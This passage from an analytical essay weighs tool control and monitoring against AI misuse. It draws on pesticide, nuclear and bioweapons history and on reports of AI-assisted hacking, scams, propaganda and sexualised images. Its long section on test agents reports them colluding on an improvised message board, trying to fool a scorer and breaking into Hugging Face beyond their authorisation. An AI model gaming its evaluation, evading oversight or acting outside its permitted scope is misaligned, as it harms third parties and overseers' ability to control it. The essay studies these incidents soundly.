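Sri Lanka provides a cleaner test of tool control, because its government restricted pesticides without trying to judge who might misuse them. The country's suicide rate peaked at 47 per 100,000 people in 1995, one of the highest in the world, and many of the deaths were from pesticides. From the 1980s, regulators withdrew the pesticides most dangerous to people, with major bans in 1995 and 1998 and another round between 2008 and 2011.

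Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Pesticide Regulations on Suicide in Sri Lanka*, found that the country's suicide rate had halved by 2005, with 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. Trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war didn't appear to explain the fall. The World Health Organization puts the total fall at 70% and estimates that about 93,000 lives were saved between 1995 and 2015. Better medical care may account for some of the improvement.

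Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) measured substitution most directly, in *Suicide Prevention Through Means Restriction*. Between 2011 and 2015, after the last round of bans, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while all other suicides rose from 9.9 to 10.1. Even if the bans caused that entire rise, substitution offset only about 5% of the fall in pesticide suicides. In the first section's invented example, attackers who switched tools offset more than half of the restriction's benefit.

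The main reason for the difference is probably that many suicidal crises are brief, and people who survive an attempt often don't try again. An attacker who plans for months has time to look for another tool. NRA-ILA quotes the criminologist James Alan Fox, who wrote in 2012 that mass killers find the means whatever the legal obstacles. The Sri Lankan result therefore applies better to impulsive misuse of AI, such as making a sexual image of a classmate, than to a planned attack. Even a small obstacle might prevent much of the impulsive misuse.

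The bans also left farmers with less toxic alternatives, and researchers found no sign that harvests suffered. Removing only the dangerous part of a general AI model is harder, as the earlier phishing example showed. Regulators could stop pesticides at the border and had years to assess each new product, but anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad on the day it comes out. However, the provider of a hosted model can refuse one request and answer the next, while nobody watches how a farmer uses a pesticide.

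### The nuclear states Kennedy feared

Governments can enforce bans on guns and pesticides, but no similar authority governs countries. If the argument from competition is right, each country will therefore acquire any weapon its rivals might acquire. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told a press conference he feared that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

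Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

Kennedy was describing what might happen unless governments acted, and they did, so the comparison doesn't prove him wrong. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, offered countries help with civil nuclear power if they renounced the bomb and accepted inspections. The comparison does count against the claim that somebody else will always build what one country declines to build, because Germany, Japan and many others could have built a bomb and haven't.

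Countries that already had nuclear weapons showed much less restraint. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Agreements kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but did not stop the American-Soviet arms race, the part of this history that most resembles a race between leading AI developers.

The scarcity of materials did a great deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can often see. Many countries also had less need for a bomb because an ally promised to protect them with its own. Even so, Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

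Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because a developer needs huge numbers of them to train the most capable models. But restricting chips limits who can make a model much more than who can use one. Someone who steals a model, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can copy it and use it repeatedly, on far fewer chips than it took to train.

Limits on chips also go out of date as technology improves. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from one decade to the next, but developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of AI capability with less computing power. The treaty's bargain also worked partly because countries could have nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons, whereas the same AI model may be useful to both a hospital and an army. If a provider monitored its own customers, that wouldn't reassure a rival government unless the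 provider let outsiders check.

### A treaty the Soviet Union signed and broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly worked on biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

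In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect the site, only to complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the Soviet weapons programme was after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the breach in 1992.

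Countries did the opposite of what military usefulness alone would predict, which is that they would give up biological weapons and keep building nuclear ones. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the side that uses them. Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, partly because officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Their limited value probably explains why so many governments agreed to a ban with no inspections. The lack of inspections left the Soviet Union free to cheat.

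Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because inspectors need something distinctive to look for. A uranium enrichment plant is hard to mistake for anything else, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The convention did nothing about slow detection or low trust, the two problems that can keep a race going in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

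AI resembles both kinds of weapon in some ways. Training a leading model takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so a rival could probably detect a large programme, though not what the developer was training or how carefully. A finished model is more like a pathogen, because both are easy to copy and fit in a small container. AI's many legitimate uses also provide cover for dangerous work, as vaccines did for Biopreparat.

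Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, 26 years after the convention took effect. Anthrax had changed little in that time, but an AI treaty that took as long would have to cover systems that nobody could have described when the talks began.

A provider's monitoring of its users would not have exposed the Soviet programme either. Such monitoring works when the provider wants to prevent misuse, but the government that ran the laboratories also commissioned the weapons.

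## What has been observed of misuse in deployed systems

Companies that host AI models can see what their customers ask for, so most public evidence of misuse comes from the companies' own reports. These reports contain a lot of detail about how people misuse AI, but little about how often.

### The GTG-1002 spying campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its programming tool Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

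Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The group's staff chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

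Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the labour and doesn't show how much of the harm depended on AI. Unlike the uplift trials, the campaign had no comparison group, and a well-funded state group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. More plausibly, AI let the same people attack more targets at once.

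The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It then expanded its detection systems, including the classifiers that flag suspicious cyber requests. Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing models despite this kind of misuse because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it sells the model, but the point about defenders is hard to dismiss.

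### Spies, students and a lone hacktivist

Less than a year later, similar methods had spread well beyond one state group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of the cyber cases. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private.

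| Who | Targets and results | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, apparently linked to the state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Built tools, carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted stolen data |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations; took student and citizen records | Looked for software flaws and collected intelligence, partly unattended |
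| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Many companies; one break-in exposed data from about 200 customers of a software provider | Nearly all the work in that break-in |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets; got into at least 14 | Looked for weaknesses, helped write attack code and built a search engine for stolen personal data |

Anthropic writes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. It believes campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The methods were mostly familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched devices, but the attacks needed less labour. If Anthropic is right, actor control now has to cover more people.

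More autonomy didn't always mean more harm. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. It also did a broader analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had identified them. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. These accounts, about 560 in all, can't be treated as a count of attacks, because one person may have several accounts and someone who writes malware may never manage to use it.

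The September report also has some evidence about tool control. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos will do for an attacker. The safeguards may be why it found none, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, or Anthropic may have missed some of the misuse.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes other parts of the report, which cover surveillance, weapons software and biology and include cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. WDBO (2026), an American radio station's website, mentions a request for help making a virus more harmful. A request shows intent, or at least interest, but the uplift trials are better evidence of whether an answer would help the person asking.

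### Scams and propaganda

Fraudsters use AI for more ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and messages, translate between supervisors and staff, and produce daily reports on how much money to demand from each victim. A few users listed their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

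The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. In another case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud, and a public FBI warning about the same scheme supported OpenAI's findings. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI was still finding such groups in August, when it banned accounts linked to scams in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocked new registrations.

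Most covert propaganda has reached few people. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports similar results for two groups of accounts, likely from China, that criticised American data centres and tariffs. In August, OpenAI banned another group of accounts, from Russia, which *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) links to the promotion of a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

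In experiments, AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, but a propagandist has to find an audience first. OpenAI compared posts that one Russian-linked operation had generated in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operation that used Claude reached a real audience because it had a radio station.

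On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more successful operation. Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the operation's impact at five on a six-point scale, the first case it had placed at that level, because politicians in several countries had probably commented in response. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events for which they could falsely take credit. Propagandists want to impress their superiors, so their internal reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

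The same announcement covered an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. In both operations, people had to build a false identity that editors or experts would trust, and AI helped with the writing.

### Grok's images of real people

People needed almost no organisation to misuse Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to edit photos of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly.

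The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times separately estimated that it made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center didn't examine users' requests, so its total may include images of invented people or of people who had consented. Even so, its estimate works out to about 190 images a minute, far more than any police force could investigate one by one.

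Musk first responded in line with the tool view, by threatening users. On 3 January 2026, he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then limited image requests on the site to paying subscribers, who are easier to identify. On 14 January, it changed the tool for everyone, announcing that it had blocked Grok on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing.

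After the change, Reuters reporters tested Grok's chatbot with photos of themselves and one another. It still made sexualised images in most of their first tests, including after they had said that the person didn't consent.

Regulators mainly acted against the company. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. The European Commission opened one later that month. Several governments have also turned to laws on tools that make intimate images, which a later section covers.

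People could already make such images with photo-editing software or specialised apps, but Grok reduced the effort to one short message on a site where the victim's photo was often already posted. The Sri Lankan pesticide bans suggest that even small obstacles matter for impulsive misuse like this. Both counts cover the days before X changed the tool, so they can't show how well the change worked.

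### The ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A case in Canada tests whether watching and banning users can prevent violence. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

Automated systems and human reviewers had flagged the account for conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do and that some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided not to, because it judged that the conversations didn't meet its threshold at the time, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It also said it had to consider users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

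The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker had a second account, which it found only after the police released the attacker's name.

In late February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules for contacting the police. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would treat a threat as serious. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. It said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it banned in June.

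It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned to their owner. The conversations might have led them to investigate again, or they might have decided that the conversations added little to what they already knew.

OpenAI's monitoring detected a dangerous person, which many kinds of screening fail to do. Banning an account, however, protects the service but not the people the user might harm. The case for reporting more accounts is strong here because everyone now knows what happened. But in June 2025, OpenAI had to distinguish one future attacker from many more people who were writing fiction, venting anger or describing violent thoughts they would never act on.

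### Where refused and banned users go

OpenAI's February report describes an unusually clear case of substitution. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

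The substitute plan achieved very little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with fewer than ten views and a cartoon with 108 views, the most of any on its site. The user reported that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those removals may have limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did, although nobody knows how a plan written with ChatGPT would have performed.

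The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run copies of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. Use of several models had already become more common by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One Russian operation returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models.

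When a model refuses a request, the user sometimes settles for a milder version of the same act. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. Those claims are still disinformation, but they are less likely to get a particular person arrested.

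There is also evidence that open-weight models aren't a perfect substitute. Anthropic describes a criminal market in stolen access to Claude, which would make little sense if free models were just as good. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping among other things to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

Stolen access also makes account bans less effective. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely through other customers' access, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate users. Closing such an account cuts off the victim, and the thief can still look for another account to use.

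Some users don't switch models even when they easily could. The two Chinese-origin operations in OpenAI's June report used an American model to criticise American AI, although Chinese models were available. OpenAI says it can't tell why.

### What a few months' delay is worth

The effect of a refusal or a ban depends partly on how far behind the alternatives are. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A company that withholds a new capability therefore delays a determined attacker by months, or longer if the attacker can't run an open-weight model or needs something it does badly.

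Months can matter when each new model is much better than the last. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes three security researchers in India who were looking for flaws under OpenAI's reward scheme. With Claude Opus 4.8, they found weaknesses in software used by OpenAI's community forum but couldn't exploit them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the researchers could get into some users' ChatGPT accounts. One of them estimated that the work, which took less than three days, would have taken him two to three months without AI. This is one experienced team's account, and another day's work might have helped even without the new model, but an attacker limited to the older model could have failed to get in.

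A simple calculation, with invented growth rates, gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose that the harm attackers can do with the best model available to them doubles every *T* months, and that controls on hosted models keep them *L* months behind. At any given time, the controls reduce the harm by a share of

1 − 2^(−*L*/*T*).

With a delay of four months, this is 21% if harm doubles every year and 50% if it doubles every four months. With a delay of seven months, the figures are 33% and 70%. The same delay matters more when progress is fast, because a model from a few months ago is then much weaker than a current one. The calculation leaves out defence, and it assumes that the controls work perfectly on hosted models and that every attacker switches to an open-weight one.

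Defenders can gain more from a delay if they use it to fix security flaws. An organisation that fixed 20% of its remaining flaws each month would have fixed 59% after four months and 79% after seven. Trusted access, which gives stronger capabilities only to vetted users, is meant to reserve this time for defenders. Many organisations take much longer to update their software, though, and would gain little from a short delay.

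The value of delay also depends on the kind of harm. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but a few months is little time to prepare for a new pathogen. The delay has largely run out for sexualised images, since older open-weight models can already make them. Any remaining benefit comes from the inconvenience of finding and running such a model.

Until an open-weight model catches up, a provider can refuse requests, study how people misuse the capability and improve its safeguards. Even a four-month delay therefore gives providers and authorities some time to learn what misuse looks like while they can still observe it.

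### What the reports don't count

A company can report only the misuse that it detects and chooses to publish. If the 832 accounts Anthropic banned were 90% of those that broke its cyber rules, the total would be about 920. If they were 10%, it would be 8,320. Readers can't tell from the number of bans which total is closer to the truth. An increase in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or more customers.

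The companies' motives are mixed. A report that attackers chose Claude for difficult work also advertises Claude's abilities, and a list of bans makes the company look vigilant. WDBO notes that Anthropic published its September report two days after a researcher announced his resignation over safety, and while the company was planning to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's June report defended the company against false claims about its data security and described American data centres as the foundation of the country's technological leadership. These motives don't make the cases false, but they may affect which ones the companies publish.

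Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of one method that the Russian-speaking spies used against hotel guests. The investigators at All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the operation in the Central African Republic. Other details, including the 80% to 90% estimate for GTG-1002, are based on logs that only Anthropic can see.

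Even a provider with perfect detection would see only part of an operation. Anthropic writes that it cannot see propaganda once the material leaves its service, and that in the GTG-1002 investigation it could see only the group's use of Claude.

Open-weight models leave an even larger gap, because no provider sees how people use them. Police or victims may discover the harm without learning which model the attacker used. OpenAI learned about the locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models in the Chinese operation only because an official used ChatGPT to edit his paperwork.

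## Incidents in which no user intended harm

Nobody asked for the Hugging Face attack mentioned in the first section. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment apart from free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

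### A hacking test that left the test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the most its models could do. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, in isolated environments without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

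Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the specified way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents weren't supposed to communicate with each other, but they all installed software from the same internal package service, and on 8 July some found they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They handed out assignments and looked for ways to cheat that would work on any task. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

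Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read the benchmark's paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they didn't simply submit the flags. OpenAI ran no such check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have got a perfect score at once, but hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected.

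This led the agents to Hugging Face in search of records of other test runs. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several parts of its infrastructure. About 700 agents took part. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

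The two reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and the investigators had no time to check its sorting closely. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score. An employee who worked on the company's own account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

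The attack wasn't a misunderstanding either. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of logs and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting machines. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. "Malfunction" is an awkward word for this, because a system that malfunctions, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road, doesn't first note what it is about to do wrong.

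### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI had several chances to intervene, according to its own timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service during training | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | Staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and advised that it didn't have to stop |
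| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the break-in and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, added restrictions and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the attack |

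The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June were in the best position to prevent the attack. They had found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp how significant this was in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

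Hugging Face ended the attack, but most of the agents had already stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. OpenAI discovered its role a week later. It then paused some of its work, as the next section describes.

Better vetting of users would have made no difference, because the users were OpenAI's own researchers, who had instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

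### Other tests that went wrong

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a cyber test. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The figure applies to agents told to hack something, which most customers don't ask for.

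Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be limited to one OpenAI model.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report from a chatbot wrongly warned US forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

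Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had produced its contents and called off the operation.

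CNN relied on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, and neither the command nor the Pentagon had made an official statement. It isn't publicly known which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product.

This case is closer to an ordinary faulty instrument than the Hugging Face attack is, because the chatbot only answered a question and people did everything else. But the chatbot also helped make the error look like any other intelligence report, so commanders had little reason to doubt it. Using such a tool may also make people less careful. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research that found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

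Analysts also make serious mistakes without AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, who say that human analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The technology site The Decoder reports that the US military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and that it is unclear whether anyone used it in that campaign. The near miss with the ship therefore can't show that AI makes military intelligence worse overall, because that would require comparing analysts' error rates with and without it.

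### Were these operator failures?

Someone who holds the tool view can accept all these facts and still say that people were at fault each time. OpenAI's staff used a benchmark with impossible tasks, switched off the filters and let thousands of agents share one service. They restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over that service. They had also trained the research model to be persistent and had unintentionally rewarded it for cheating, which OpenAI found had increased during the training runs behind the model. Anthropic's staff set up their tests wrongly, and the analyst didn't check the chatbot's answer. On this view, AI is no more to blame than a plane that crashes after bad maintenance, and all of these people needed to do their jobs better.

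This is mostly right about blame, but it less clearly shows that the danger lies with operators. If the danger did lie with them, a competent, well-meaning operator should have been able to foresee and avoid each of these incidents.

Anthropic's case clearly meets that test. Anyone who evaluates a model's ability to hack should make sure it can't reach real targets, and describing the setup as "misconfigured" is close to an admission that someone failed to do this.

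The false intelligence report was also foreseeable, because chatbots are well known for making things up. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the military had no common guidelines for catching them. The analyst could have checked the answer against the cargo list. A commander who received a normal-looking report would have found the error much harder to catch, and competence wouldn't have helped much unless analysts had been required to disclose their use of AI.

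How much of the Hugging Face attack an operator could have foreseen depends on the date. AI developers have known for about a decade that models find unintended ways to score well on tests. Early in May, a careful operator could have expected cheating, but probably not that agents would recruit one another through a package service. Even one of the investigators, whose job is to study this kind of behaviour, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack surprised her.

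By 7 July, the risk was much easier to foresee. OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take administrator control of a shared service. In May, agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials, though OpenAI may have learned this only when it investigated the attack. Even without predicting the victim or the method, staff could have seen that a test of hacking skills shouldn't restart on a service that agents had just broken into. On the legal scale in the first section, the restart looks closer to negligence than to pure accident, even if no single person knew all the facts.

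Most of these failures were foreseeable, at least in outline, which is a point in favour of the tool view. But the precautions a competent operator would have taken are mainly forms of tool control. They include sealing the test environment, giving each agent its own package service, leaving some safeguards on and not rewarding cheating in training. OpenAI's plan lists similar measures, along with closer monitoring of agents and faster incident response. None of these measures involves finding out whether an operator has bad intentions.

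The harm an ordinary mistake can do also depends on the tool. OpenAI restarted its tests too early, and four days later its agents were inside another company's servers. A company that makes the same mistake with a faulty spreadsheet program may lose some work.

A large number of agents makes the operator's job harder still. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. The chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is

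1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*.

If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for 100 agents, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000. If the agents share a message board, one success is enough for all of them. An operator who watched 100 agents behave perfectly would learn very little about what 30,000 would do.

### From tests to ordinary use

These incidents don't show how often agents do such things for ordinary customers. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also gave some agents far larger budgets than its public products allow, and found that agents that could reason more were more likely to join the message board.

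The incidents can't show how the same models behave with normal safeguards either, because those safeguards were off. A later OpenAI experiment found that using ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same benchmark more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has a strong interest in reassuring its customers. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess the safeguards, but they think the cyber filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

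Even if the hundredfold figure is right, the risk still depends on the number of agents. In the invented example, the chance for 10,000 agents would drop from 63% to 1%, but with a million agents it would be 63% again.

Impossible tasks are also common outside hacking tests. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, with links to files the agent couldn't open, and it tried to break into the package service to get online. Another training task required a social media post to show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. These examples come from training, so they don't show how often finished products do this, but an office worker could easily make either request.

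The investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether the agents would have done something worse, which safeguards were active, and whether the developer's fixes deal with the cause.

Another published case involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The published cases are only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Estimating the true rate would require the number of ordinary agent runs and a reliable way to spot unauthorised actions in them. OpenAI has searched millions of past runs for behaviour like that in the attack, but those runs came from training and testing, not from customers.

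## How laboratories and governments behaved under rivalry

The record of 2026 only partly supports the claim that rivalry makes every controller race. Developers changed their safety policies to allow for what rivals might do, and the US government punished a supplier for keeping two limits on the use of its model. But the supplier had refused to drop them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their own training.

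The people who made these decisions had billions of dollars at stake, unlike the strangers who raced each other for £2. But the decision-makers' conduct is harder to interpret, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without rivals.

### Safety policies with an exception for rivals

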